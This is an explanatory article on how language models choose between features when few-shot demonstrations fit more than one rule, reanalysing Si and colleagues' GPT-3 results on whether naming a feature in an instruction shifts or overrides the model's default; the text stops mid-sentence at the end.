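# Telling a language model which feature to use when its examples fit more than one rule

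## What is left open when the examples fit two rules?

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text a user gives it. In-context learning means learning a task from the prompt alone, without changing the weights.

The usual way to show a language model a task is to put solved cases in the prompt. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, calls these cases demonstrations. A prompt with none is zero-shot, a prompt with one is one-shot, and a prompt with several is few-shot. For example, someone who wants a model to correct English sentences can write three faulty sentences with their corrections, add a fourth faulty sentence, and let the model continue the series. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*,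 a guide to its current Claude models, still recommends including a few examples, varied enough that the model doesn't pick up "unintended patterns".

An unintended pattern is easy to produce by accident. Take a prompt with these four demonstrations:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| A gorgeous film, and funny too. | 1 |
| The best thriller I have seen in years. | 1 |
| Cold soup and a rude waiter. | 0 |
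| The pizza tasted of cardboard. | 0 |

The next review in the prompt is "The dumplings were delicious", and the model has to supply the label. The answer is 1 if 1 stands for praise and 0 for complaint, but 0 if 1 stands for films and 0 for restaurants. The four demonstrations fit both rules equally well.

A feature is a property of the input that could determine the label, such as sentiment or topic. Demonstrations are underspecified when two or more features predict their labels equally well. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used such demonstrations in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. For film and restaurant reviews, they found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had a strong bias towards sentiment.

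The same thing can happen in ordinary office work. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) describes an employee who uses a model to write commands that create cloud storage for named people. Both demonstrations place the storage in a Japanese data region, and both happen to involve Japanese names. The employee then requests storage for Margaret Richards. Although each input is clear, the demonstrations don't show whether the company keeps everything in Japan or chooses the region to match the person's name.

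More demonstrations of the same sort would not help, and strictly speaking, any finite set of demonstrations fits more than one rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. That person's answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", a rule that gives the same sums for those numbers and 5 for everything else. Infinitely many other rules fit the answers too.

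So something other than the examples has to make the choice. Machine learning has an old word for it. The word is bias. On the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote, a bias is anything besides consistency with the examples that leads a learner to pick one generalization rather than another. Bias in this sense is no defect, since a learner without it could not go beyond its examples at all. The feature that a model tends to use when the demonstrations don't decide is its default feature. (Si and colleagues use "default" a little differently, for the label that a dataset originally came with, whether or not the model leans that way.)

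According to Si and colleagues, in-context learning from so few examples can succeed if the model's bias happens to suit the task or if the user can impose a bias that does. One way to impose a bias is to choose better demonstrations. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) separates "ambiguous" demonstrations, which several plausible rules explain, from "identifying" ones, which point more strongly to a single rule. In the prompt above, a positive restaurant review with the label 0 would be identifying, because it rules out sentiment. It would not exclude rules analogous to quaddition, but it would decide between the candidates on a shortlist, which is normally all a user needs.

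The other way is to say in words which feature defines the task. Whether a model follows that statement depends partly on how its developers trained it.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Language models are typically trained in two stages, which *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes as pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of text, and its weights change to make each actual next token (a word or piece of a word) more probable given the tokens before it. A model with only this training is a base model. In post-training, developers train the model to do what users ask. A common first step is instruction tuning, which uses instructions paired with good responses and updates the model based only on its predictions of the responses. Developers often then train the model further on human preferences between responses.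 From here on, an instruction-tuned model means one that has had this kind of training.

Instruction tuning keeps the task of predicting the next token, but it changes how a model responds to a written instruction. A base model continues the instruction as it would any other text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, states flatly that models with only pre-training complete text and do not follow instructions. Chan and colleagues give the example of a textbook that might print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake. A base model that reproduces this pattern has done well at what its training rewarded, although it has given a wrong answer.

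If a base model labels by sentiment after an instruction to label by topic, that does not necessarily mean it is unable to label by topic, because a document can open with one instruction and continue with something else. The same result is more clearly a failure in an instruction-tuned model, because its later training was meant to make it follow instructions.

### Measuring which feature a model uses

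A single dumpling review would show only which feature a model followed on that review. To measure a tendency, Si and colleagues define two functions, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each of which takes a text and returns 0 or 1. In the running example, $h_1$ is sentiment (1 for positive) and $h_2$ is topic (1 for film). The two functions agree on every demonstration, where their shared value is the label, and disagree on every test input. Such an input is a disambiguating test example, because the model's label for it must match one feature and not the other.

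The score for a feature $h$ is the share of test inputs on which the model's label $f(x)$ equals $h(x)$:

$$\text{accuracy on } h = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x)=h(x)]$$

Here $D_{\text{test}}$ is the set of test inputs, $|D_{\text{test}}|$ is their number, and the bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Si and colleagues call this $h$-accuracy; a plainer name is "feature accuracy". It differs from ordinary accuracy because neither feature is the right answer until someone decides what the task is.

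Ten invented test reviews show the calculation. The last two columns give an imaginary model's labels, first without an instruction and then with an instruction to label by topic.

| Test review | Sentiment | Topic | Model, no instruction | Model, topic named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noodles were superb. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Our waiter could not have been kinder. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Best tacos in town. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
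| A cosy room and a perfect risotto. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I would cross the city for that soup. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The plot made no sense. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two hours of wooden acting. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A sequel that nobody needed. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I walked out of the cinema. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A dull script, badly filmed. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without an instruction, the model's labels match sentiment on eight reviews and topic on two (the risotto and the sequel), so sentiment accuracy is 0.8 and topic accuracy is 0.2. The two accuracies always add up to 1 if the model answers with one of the two labels, because the features never agree on a test input and each answer therefore matches exactly one of them. Si and colleagues ensure that it does by comparing only the probabilities of the two label words, the words that stand for the classes, and taking the higher. Where a model can write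 anything, as in the tests of Tamkin and colleagues, an answer such as "Z" matches neither feature and the sum falls below 1.

A score of 0.5 means no overall preference between the two features only if the test set is balanced, with as many positive restaurant reviews as negative film reviews. On the ten reviews above, a model that always answers 1 matches sentiment five times and topic five times, so it scores 0.5 on each. With seven positive restaurant reviews and three negative film reviews, the same model would score 0.7 on sentiment and appear to prefer it, even though it ignores the review. Even on a balanced set, a model can score 0.5 by guessing, by always giving the same answer, or by following sentiment for some reviews and topic for others.

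Ten reviews are also far too few. If the answers are independent and the true rate is one half, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten test inputs and about 1.4 points with the 1,200 that Si and colleagues used. A larger test set doesn't reduce the error from an unlucky choice of demonstrations, so they also averaged the results over three different sets of demonstrations.

Known biases of language models that are unrelated to sentiment or topic could still distort the score. A model may favour whichever label is more frequent in the prompt, so each prompt contains sixteen demonstrations, eight with each label. It may also favour the labels nearest the end of the prompt, so the demonstrations appear in random order.

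The remaining bias is towards one label word, whatever the input. The usual form of label calibration corrects this by estimating the bias on an input without content and dividing it out. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.4 on an empty review, and 0.55 and 0.45 on a real one. Without calibration, the label for the real review is 1. Dividing by the empty-review values gives scores of about 0.92 for "1" and 1.13 for "0", so the label becomes 0.

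Calibration cannot remove every association a label word has. If "1" goes more naturally with praise than with films, that association favours sentiment even after a correction for the overall frequency of "1". Tamkin and colleagues address this by randomising which class is labelled X and which is labelled Y. They also randomise the order and format of the examples.

### What an instruction has to settle

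Kripke's sceptic would point out that even a written rule is open to unintended interpretations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The ambiguities that cause trouble in prompts are more ordinary. "Label these reviews by length" identifies the feature, but it doesn't specify how long a review must be to count as long, or whether long reviews get a 1 or a 0. A usable instruction specifies the feature, the values or threshold that divide the inputs, and the label for each group.

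The demonstrations can supply part of the rule. In the film and restaurant prompt, the words "label by topic" would be enough, since every demonstration about a film is labeled 1. Length also needs a cutoff, which the demonstrations may not determine. If the short demonstrations have at most 30 words and the long ones have at least 55, cutoffs of 40 and 50 words both fit but give different labels to a 45-word review. Si and colleagues therefore stated the full rule. In their length instruction for reviews, they ask whether the review is longer than 40 words and assign 1 to shorter reviews and 0 to longer ones.

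That wording could be confusing because the question is whether the review is *longer*, but the label "1", which many readers would take as yes, goes to *shorter* reviews. Another instruction has the same problem: the question is whether a sentence contains a negation word, but sentences without one are labeled 1. A model could judge length perfectly and still swap the labels. On a disambiguating test set, the reverse of the length label is, by construction, the sentiment label, so the model would score 0 on length and 1 on sentiment, exactly as if it had ignored the instruction. The demonstrations show the correct assignment, which makes a full reversal unlikely, but a low score on the named feature does not by itself prove that the model used its default feature.

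High scores are also hard to interpret. Si and colleagues compare a prompt that has an instruction with one that has none, so any gain could come from the name of the feature, the threshold, the label assignment, or simply being told that there is a classification task. Tamkin and colleagues isolate the effect of the name. Their sentences each carry two features (*The duck is in the canyon* has an animal and an outdoor location), and the model gets two labelled sentences that fit either feature, followed by a third that separates them. One version of the instruction says to output X if the sentence contains an animal and Y otherwise. The other uses the same wording but replaces the feature with "[category withheld]". Both versions explain the output format, so a difference in accuracy between them comes from naming the feature.

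### Shifting a preference and overriding it

In the last column of the table of ten reviews, the instruction doubles topic accuracy from 0.2 to 0.4, but it still fails in that a user who asked for topic gets the sentiment label on six of the ten reviews. An instruction shifts a preference when it raises accuracy on the named feature, and overrides the preference when it raises that accuracy from below 50% to above it.

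The size of a gain does not show whether an instruction has overridden the model's default feature or only reduced its use. If accuracy on the named feature rises from 5% to 35%, the model still uses the default feature in about two answers in three. A rise from 45% to 55% is a third as large but does override the default, although the model barely preferred it to begin with. If accuracy is already 95%, no instruction can add more than five points, however well the model follows it. Averages over many features mix these cases, so the starting accuracy should be reported with the gain.

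Fifty per cent is also a low standard. Above it, the model uses the named feature more often than the default, but a model at 55% would still mislabel nearly half of the reviews on which the two features disagree.

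## How much does naming the feature shift the model's choice?

The size of the shift depends almost entirely on the model. Si and colleagues ran the same prompts through two versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and davinci. Naming a feature in the instruction raised text-davinci-002's use of that feature by 12 to 24 percentage points on average. The instructions changed davinci's choices very little, and the small change had almost nothing to do with which feature they named.

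Davinci is a base model and text-davinci-002 is instruction-tuned, although the two also differ in their pre-training data. Si and colleagues queried both through OpenAI's API in January 2023. They left out smaller versions of GPT-3, which often did no better than chance on the harder tasks. The figures describe how these two old models behaved, and both are far behind the models in use in 2026.

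### Four tasks and 22 pairs of features

Si and colleagues built their ambiguous prompts from real datasets that people had already labelled. They paired each dataset's label with several other features of the same texts and report results for 22 pairs.

| Task | Texts | Dataset's own label | Alternative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | IMDb film reviews; Yelp reviews of restaurants and services | Positive or negative | Source (IMDb or Yelp); length; final punctuation mark; the word "food"; the word "nice"; a word in capitals |
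| Toxicity | Comments from the CivilComments dataset | Toxic or not | Gender, sexuality, race or religion of the people mentioned (two pairs for religion); length; a word in capitals |
| Entailment | Pairs of sentences from the MultiNLI dataset | Whether the first sentence implies the second | Source of the text (two pairs); whether the second sentence is shorter; whether it has a negation word; whether all its words occur in the first |
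| Question answering | Passages with a yes-or-no question, from the BoolQ dataset | Yes or no | Question word; passage length; whether all the question's words occur in the passage; whether the question contains "same as" |

The source of a review, IMDb or Yelp, is the feature that the running example calls topic.

In the test of sentiment against length, the sixteen demonstrations are eight positive reviews of under 40 words, labelled 1, and eight negative reviews of over 40 words, labelled 0. The 1,200 test reviews reverse the combination, so half are long and positive and half are short and negative. The basic prompt contains only the texts, each after the word "Input:", and the labels, each after the word "Label:". To test an instruction, Si and colleagues added it at the top without changing the rest of the format.

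Every pair includes the dataset's own label, so the experiment has no case in which, for example, length competes with punctuation and a user asks for one of them. This affects how to interpret the averages, because the dataset's own label is usually the feature a person would guess first, and the alternatives are mostly features nobody would normally use to sort reviews or questions.

### The defaults without an instruction

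The next table gives each model's average accuracy on the dataset's own label when the prompt has no instruction. Subtracting that figure from 100% gives the model's accuracy on the alternative features.

| Task | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Toxicity | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Entailment | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Question answering | 38.2% | 73.4% |

On reviews, text-davinci-002 used sentiment almost every time. Its sentiment accuracy ranged from 92.4% against topic to 99.1% against the final punctuation mark. Davinci was nearly as consistent on five of the six pairs, with at least 92% for sentiment, but against topic it followed sentiment on 56.1% of the test reviews and topic on 43.9%. Si and colleagues write that both models have a strong tendency to use sentiment rather than other features, topic included, but their figures show that davinci only slightly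 favored sentiment over topic.

On sentence pairs, the two models had opposite defaults. Text-davinci-002 used the dataset's own label on 60% to 80% of the test items in every entailment and question-answering comparison, while davinci mostly used the alternative feature. Si and colleagues say davinci prefers shallow lexical features, such as whether two sentences share their words. That fits the question-answering results, where davinci favoured each of the four alternatives by a moderate margin. On entailment, however, much of its preference was for the source of the text (government documents against fiction or telephone conversations) rather than a lexical feature. Davinci followed the source 88.5% of the time, but followed the other three alternatives only about 55% of the time on average. When the alternative was the presence of negation words, it slightly favoured the entailment label.

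Davinci may also score low on entailment because it can't judge entailment well, rather than because it prefers another feature. A model that can't reliably tell whether one sentence implies another can't use that feature, and it will score well on any easier feature that fits the demonstrations. Feature accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

For toxicity, Si and colleagues report no clear preference in either model. Text-davinci-002 was within about eight percentage points of an even split on every pair. Davinci was close to even between toxicity and the group of people a comment mentioned, but it favoured length (63.4%) and capitals (67.6%) over toxicity. An even split could also mean that a model was guessing.

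Without an instruction, text-davinci-002 sorted reviews by punctuation 0.9% of the time and comments by religion 58% of the time. An instruction would therefore have to change many more of the model's choices to make it sort consistently by punctuation than by religion.

### The average effect of an instruction

Si and colleagues wrote one instruction for each feature, including the dataset's own label, and measured how much each instruction raised accuracy on the feature it named.

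| Feature named in the instruction | Model | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own label | davinci | 39.5% | 41.1% | +1.6 |
| Dataset's own label | text-davinci-002 | 59.1% | 71.3% | +12.2 |
| Alternative feature | davinci | 46.9% | 44.5% | −2.4 |
| Alternative feature | text-davinci-002 | 30.5% | 54.7% | +24.2 |

On average, text-davinci-002 was twice as responsive to an instruction to use the alternative feature as to one to use the dataset's own label, but the two averages cover different data. Si and colleagues left the sentiment data out of the tests that named the dataset's own label because the models already used sentiment nearly all the time and had little room to improve. The upper half of the table therefore covers 16 pairs and the lower half covers 22.

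They can be put on the same footing. Weighting every pair equally reproduces the published averages. With the same weighting on only the 16 pairs without sentiment data, text-davinci-002's accuracy on the alternative features rose from 40.9% to 60.6%. That gain of 19.7 points is still larger than 12.2, but not twice as large. On the six pairs with sentiment data, its average accuracy on the alternative rose from 2.7% to 38.9%. This was the largest gain in points, but the model still gave the sentiment label for most of the test reviews in those pairs when instructed to use another feature.

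The same arithmetic explains why the table shows a gain of 1.6 points for davinci with one instruction and a loss of 2.4 with the other. On the 16 common pairs, davinci's accuracy on the dataset's own label was 39.5% with no instruction, 41.2% with an instruction to use that label, and 41.9% with an instruction to use the *alternative*. Both instructions moved davinci slightly towards the dataset's own label, but the table scores them against opposite features, so the second shift appears as a loss.

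Si and colleagues group the 16 pairs into 13 rows of results. In every row, davinci's accuracy on the dataset's own label differs by at most about four points between the two instructions, so large shifts in opposite directions are not cancelling out in these averages. In the row with the largest difference, accuracy is higher when the instruction names the alternative feature. In this experiment, davinci appeared to label the same way whichever feature the instruction named. Si and colleagues therefore advise against relying on instructions to specify a feature for models without instruction tuning.

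For text-davinci-002, the equivalent figures are 71.3% when the instruction names the dataset's own label and 39.4% when it names the alternative, a difference of about 32 points. This is arguably the best measure of what naming a feature did, because both prompts have a full instruction at the top, so the presence of an instruction can't explain the difference. The "[category withheld]" prompts of Tamkin and colleagues are a stricter control, since the two instructions here differ in more than the feature they name.

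Text-davinci-002 used the named alternative 54.7% of the time on average, just over the 50% at which naming a feature overrides the model's preference instead of only shifting it. The figure ranged from about 15% to 98.9% across individual features, so the average does not describe the model's typical behavior.

### Topic against sentiment

The 98.9% figure is for the film and restaurant reviews, which Si and colleagues use as the illustration on the first page of their paper. That test set has 600 positive Yelp reviews and 600 negative IMDb reviews.

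Without an instruction, text-davinci-002 used topic for 7.6% of the 1,200 reviews. It usually followed sentiment, labeling nearly every positive restaurant review 1 and nearly every negative film review 0. With the instruction at the top of the prompt, it used topic for 98.9%. The instruction almost completely reversed a strong default, even though the demonstrations still fitted sentiment as well as before.

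The same instruction to label by topic had the opposite effect on davinci. It used topic for 43.9% of reviews (about 527) without the instruction and 22.4% (about 269) with it.

Si and colleagues don't explain why an instruction to sort by source would push a model towards sentiment. A base model may use the instruction as a clue to the kind of document it is continuing. Much of the text that introduces lists of reviews labelled 1 or 0 is probably about sentiment, so an instruction to predict something from a review could make sentiment labels more likely whatever else it says. One way to test this would be to instruct davinci to label the same reviews by sentiment and see whether its preference for topic fell by a similar amount. Si and colleagues have no result for this because they dropped the sentiment data from that half of the experiment. They say the models already had a near-perfect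 preference for sentiment, but that reason applies much less well to this pair, where davinci's preference was 56%.

Chance may also have played a part. Davinci began close to an even split, where a different set of sixteen demonstrations could easily tip a model either way, and each figure is an average over only three such sets. The 21.5-point fall is large, but it comes from a single pair, and davinci's average over all 22 pairs fell by only 2.4 points.

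The illustration is also a little misleading about what the user has to write. It shows the instruction as "Classify based on the topic." The instruction used in the experiments, listed in the paper's appendix, is longer and doesn't contain the word "topic". It is a question about whether the review comes from IMDb's film reviews (labeled 1) or Yelp's restaurant and service reviews (labeled 0).

The 98.9% result is for the long version. The paper gives no figure for the short one, though it ought to be enough with these demonstrations. Someone who read only the first page could mistakenly attribute the result to the five-word version.

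The topic pair is also the most favourable case in the study. Text-davinci-002 gained 91.3 points on it, which accounts for about a sixth of the model's average gain on alternative features. Without this pair, the average over the remaining 21 would rise from 31.6% to 52.6%, a gain of 21 points instead of 24. On the other five sentiment pairs, the model used the named feature for only about 27% of the reviews. The strength of the default can't fully explain the difference, because the model started out using sentiment more than 92% of the time on all six pairs.

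### How far the result extends

These results come from only two models, both from one company. Si and colleagues acknowledge that models of other sizes or with other training data might respond differently. They also acknowledge that they used only four binary classification tasks and hand-picked features. Results could differ for a task with ten possible labels, or one where the model writes a paragraph.

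Every prompt had sixteen demonstrations, so the results don't show whether an instruction has more influence with two demonstrations or less with a hundred. The experiment also didn't measure how well a model can apply a named feature when no other feature competes with it. So when text-davinci-002 didn't follow an instruction to sort by length, it may have still been sorting by sentiment or been bad at telling 35 words from 45.

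Each feature was described in only one wording, which is probably the most serious limit for anyone who wants to apply the figures. A low score may be due to the feature or to the sentence that described it, and some of the sentences were awkward. More recent work suggests that wording can matter a good deal. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) wrote three versions of each instruction. Results varied most between versions for mid-sized models, which neither reliably ignored the instruction nor reliably followed it. Text-davinci-002, which averaged 54.7%, may have been in a similar position.

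No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is by Farajidizaji and Raina, who tested instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion weights on instructions that go against the usual form of a task. In one test, the model had to report the opposite of a text's sentiment. As in the GPT-3 experiment, they took the more probable of two label words as the model's answer. All the models were good at ordinary sentiment classification, so failures on the reversed task were unlikely to come from not recognising sentiment. The small models still often gave the true sentiment, while the larger ones more reliably gave the opposite.

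Their multiple-choice test shows the same pattern. They told the models to pick an incorrect option on reading-comprehension questions. The smallest model still picked the correct option on about 96% of the questions it had got right under a normal instruction, and the largest did so on about 4%.

This is evidence about overriding a habit with an instruction, but the habit comes from the model's familiarity with the task rather than from ambiguous examples, since the prompts contain no demonstrations. The instruction is also stranger, because "give the opposite sentiment" requires the model to work out the sentiment and then reverse it, whereas "label by source" only requires it to attend to a different feature.

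Two other studies each share one part of the design. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) test a user's instruction, such as always to answer in a particular language, that conflicts with the pattern in a series of earlier assistant replies. In the GPT-3 experiment, the named feature fits all sixteen demonstrations, so a model can follow the instruction without departing from any example. That ought to make the instruction easier to follow, which makes the many low scores of text-davinci-002 more striking. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studies text length, one of the alternative features in the GPT-3 experiment, as a bias in in-context learning, and reports that earlier research largely ignored it.

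The Qwen3.5 results give some reason to expect that a large current model would use a named feature more often than text-davinci-002 did. No one has yet measured the difference with sixteen ambiguous demonstrations in the prompt.

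## Which defaults resist, and why?

How well a default holds depends on which feature the instruction names. The source instruction almost completely reversed text-davinci-002's preference for sentiment, but when told to sort the same reviews by final punctuation mark, the model still used sentiment for about 85% of them.

An instruction may fail to change which feature the model uses because the model's default is too strong, or because the model can't detect the named feature. Each explanation fits some of the features in the GPT-3 experiment, but at least one feature fits neither explanation.

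### Results feature by feature

The table gives text-davinci-002's accuracy on each alternative feature, from the appendix of the paper by Si and colleagues. It has 18 rows for the 22 pairs because they averaged some closely related pairs, such as the two for "food" and "nice".

| Texts | Named feature | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Source (IMDb or Yelp) | 7.6% | 98.9% |
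| Reviews | A word in capitals | 1.6% | 38.3% |
| Reviews | The word "food" or "nice" | 2.2% | 31.4% |
| Reviews | Length | 1.4% | 18.9% |
| Reviews | Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Sentence pairs | Source | 34.1% | 75.8% |
| Sentence pairs | Negation word | 34.7% | 63.4% |
| Sentence pairs | Word overlap | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Sentence pairs | Which sentence is shorter | 27.3% | 34.1% |
| Questions | Contains "same as" | 32.0% | 51.1% |
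| Questions | Passage length | 25.4% | 48.5% |
| Questions | Word overlap | 28.7% | 30.7% |
| Questions | Question word | 20.3% | 16.5% |
| Comments | Religion | 58.0% | 90.6% |
| Comments | Length | 54.1% | 80.4% |
| Comments | Gender or sexuality | 54.1% | 77.1% |
| Comments | Race | 49.1% | 66.9% |
| Comments | A word in capitals | 51.2% | 56.3% |

One of these figures corrects a misprint in the paper. For punctuation with the instruction, the paper gives 15.6%, but it gives 85.4% for sentiment, and the two add up to 101%. The correct figure for punctuation is almost certainly 14.6%, which brings the total to 100% and also reproduces the paper's average for the six pairs with review data.

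On the toxicity comments, all five rows end above 50%, but they all started close to 50% or above it. Of the other 13 rows, only four end above 50%: the two for source, the one for negation and, just barely, the one for "same as". In the rows for word overlap in sentence pairs and for the question word, the model used the named feature less with the instruction than without it.

The negation result needs some caution. In the instruction, 1 means a sentence without a negation word. Si and colleagues also tried two other prompts for this feature, one with suggestive label words and one with a fixed one-sentence explanation after each demonstration, and in both of them, 1 means a sentence *with* a negation word. If the appendix is accurate, one of the two codings contradicted the demonstrations. It was probably the one in the other two prompts, because they scored 33.8% and 43.8% while the instruction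 scored 63.4%.

Subject-matter features did best. The five rows for source, religion, gender or sexuality, and race all end at about 67% or higher, while only two of the other rows pass 60%. Si and colleagues conclude that features unrelated to meaning, such as length and word overlap, are hard to make a model use under any conditions. That conclusion is too strong, because in their own results the model sorted comments by length 80.4% of the time when the instruction named length.

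### A strong default or an undetected feature

Si and colleagues mostly attribute the low scores to the strength of the default, but for word overlap they suggest that the model may find the feature harder to recognise. If the strength of the default explains a low score, the feature should score well against any weak competitor. If the feature is hard to recognise, it should score badly against any competitor, and other kinds of prompt shouldn't help much either.

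Poor detection cannot produce a very low score by itself. Suppose a model labels a share $w$ of the test texts by the named feature and the rest by the default. Let $a$ be the share of texts on which it judges the named feature correctly, and $d$ the same for the default. A correct judgement of the default counts as a miss for the named feature, and an incorrect one counts as a match:

$$\text{accuracy on the named feature} = w\,a + (1-w)(1-d)$$

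A model that tried to label every review by length but could not judge length would have $w = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, and would score 50%. Text-davinci-002 scored 18.9%, so it must still have labeled most reviews by sentiment.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many reviews the model judged by length after the instruction. If the model used only sentiment before the instruction, the starting score of 1.4% is $1-d$. The model then used length for about 19% of reviews if it could judge length correctly for 95% of them, or about 26% if it could do so for only 70%. The estimate assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to which feature it uses, but it changes little across a wide range of abilities to judge length.

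Poor detection could still matter indirectly, since a model that can't detect one feature may fall back on another. Si and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models tended to generalise by the features that were easiest to extract from their internal representations. They add that applying this measure of extractability to in-context learning is not straightforward. If something similar happens there, a default is strong partly because it is easier to detect than its rival, and the two explanations overlap.

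### Word overlap and question words

Word overlap is the best candidate for a feature the model fails to detect. To detect it in the entailment task, the model has to check whether every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. Some pairs have only one of the two features, overlap or entailment. Every word of "The judge resigned" occurs in "The lawyer who met the judge resigned", but the longer sentence doesn't imply the shorter one. "The lawyer resigned" implies "The attorney quit", but most of the words differ.

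None of the prompts that Si and colleagues tried made text-davinci-002 use overlap much. On sentence pairs, the model scored 36.1% with suggestive label words and 42.3% with explanations. Replacing half the demonstrations with ones that fitted overlap but not entailment gave the highest score, 51.9%, but this could mean that the model had stopped using entailment and was guessing at overlap. On questions, it scored no higher than 35.5% with any prompt.

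A plausible reason for the difficulty is that with overlap, a single missing word changes the label, so the model has to compare all the words. A review, by contrast, contains many words that indicate whether it is about a film or a restaurant, and a model can ignore several of them without changing its answer.

The results for davinci, the base model, suggest that a failure to detect overlap is not the full explanation. Without any instruction, davinci matched overlap on 69.5% of the sentence pairs, so text-davinci-002, which is more capable on most tasks, can probably detect overlap at least to some degree. Davinci may have relied on something looser, such as a general similarity between the sentences. When Si and colleagues changed half of its demonstrations to favour overlap, its score stayed at about 69%, which may be close to the limit of how well it could judge the feature.

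The question-word result is much clearer. The model had to sort yes-or-no questions into those that used "is" or "was" and those that used "do", "does" or "did". The instruction reduced its use of this feature from 20.3% to 16.5%. When Si and colleagues instead replaced the labels 1 and 0 with "be" and "do", its use of the feature was 99.9%. The model could therefore detect the question word almost perfectly, but the instruction did not make it use the feature.

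The strength of the default doesn't explain this very well either. Without an instruction, the model followed the yes-or-no answer on 79.7% of these questions, which is a weaker preference than the 92.4% for sentiment that the source instruction reversed. One possibility is that the digits left the default easy to express, because 1 and 0 can stand for yes and no, while "be" and "do" can't. The word "be" is also closely related to "is" and "was", so the model could learn a simple association between the question and its label. The result shows only that a model can detect a feature perfectly well and still not use it when an instruction names it. (How label words compare with instructions in general is a separate question.)

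### The same length instruction for reviews and comments

Length is the best test of how strong the default is, because Si and colleagues used almost the same instruction for it in two datasets. Both instructions use the same 40-word cutoff and labels, and they differ mainly in whether they call the text a review or a comment. The model used length for 18.9% of the reviews and 80.4% of the comments.

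This is what one would expect if the default mattered most. Before the instruction, the model used the competing feature 98.6% of the time for reviews, where it was sentiment, but 45.9% of the time for comments, where it was toxicity. The model seems to have used toxicity less often in part because it could not match the dataset's toxicity labels very well. Even when instructed to label by toxicity, it matched them for only 60.1% of the comments on average.

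When each demonstration included an explanation such as "The comment is shorter than 40 words", and the model wrote its own explanation before each label, it sorted 96.4% of the comments by length. Detecting length was therefore not the obstacle for comments. With the label words "short" and "long", the model sorted 72.3% of the reviews by length, so it could judge their length well enough to do much better than 18.9%. Reviews may have been somewhat harder to judge than comments, for instance if more of them were close to 40 words, but that could hardly account for a gap of 61 points.

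The model also kept using sentiment when some demonstrations directly contradicted it. In one test, Si and colleagues changed half the demonstrations so that sentiment fitted only eight of the sixteen labels, while final punctuation fitted all of them. The model still labelled 98% of the test reviews by sentiment.

Capital letters don't fit this account. If a weak default were enough, the capitals instruction should have worked about as well on comments as the length instruction did. Instead, it raised the model's use of capitals only from 51.2% to 56.3%, although the same feature gained almost 37 points on reviews. The model reached 71.1% when half the demonstrations favoured capitals over toxicity, so it was capable of more. Perhaps the instruction was less clear for comments on news stories, where a word in capitals is often an acronym rather than a shouted word like "THIS", the instruction's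 example. Si and colleagues don't discuss this result.

### How far each default had to move

Percentage points are a poor way to compare features whose starting rates differ this much. For length, the instruction raised use of the feature from 1.4% to 18.9% on reviews and from 54.1% to 80.4% on comments. It looks less effective on reviews when measured in points (17.5 against 26.3), but the model used the feature more than thirteen times as often there, compared with about one and a half times as often on comments.

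Log-odds are the usual way to put such changes on a common scale. If a model uses a feature for a share $p$ of the texts, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of using length rose 16-fold on reviews, from about 0.014 to about 0.23, and 3.5-fold on comments, from about 1.2 to about 4.1.

| Named feature | Texts | Without instruction | With instruction | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
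|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Reviews | 1.4% | 18.9% | +17.5 | +2.80 |
| Length | Comments | 54.1% | 80.4% | +26.3 | +1.25 |
| Length | Passages | 25.4% | 48.5% | +23.1 | +1.02 |
| Capitals | Reviews | 1.6% | 38.3% | +36.7 | +3.64 |
| Capitals | Comments | 51.2% | 56.3% | +5.1 | +0.21 |

On this scale, the length instruction had more than twice as large an effect on reviews as on comments. An effect only as large as the one on comments would have raised the model's use of length on reviews from 1.4% to just 4.7%. Part of what looks like resistance is therefore due to the model's starting point. It began so far from 50% that it still mostly used sentiment, even after a large shift.

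Some features also hardly moved in log-odds, regardless of where they started. Five of the 18 rows changed by about 0.3 or less in either direction: word overlap in both tasks, the question word, capitals in comments, and which of two sentences is shorter. None of them involves sentiment, the strongest default in the experiment. In the review data, length changed least, by 2.80, while source changed by 7.0, so source was much more responsive than the other features and did not merely start closer to 50%.

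Si and colleagues report neither these log-odds nor the probabilities that the model gave to each label. The log-odds here come from simple arithmetic on the published shares of labels, and they could differ a good deal from changes in the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model has a margin for each review, meaning how much more probable it makes the sentiment label than the length label, measured in log-odds. An instruction that reduces every margin by the same amount $\delta$ changes the label only where the margin was smaller than $\delta$. If the margins follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with spread $s$, the log-odds of the share of labels that match length change by

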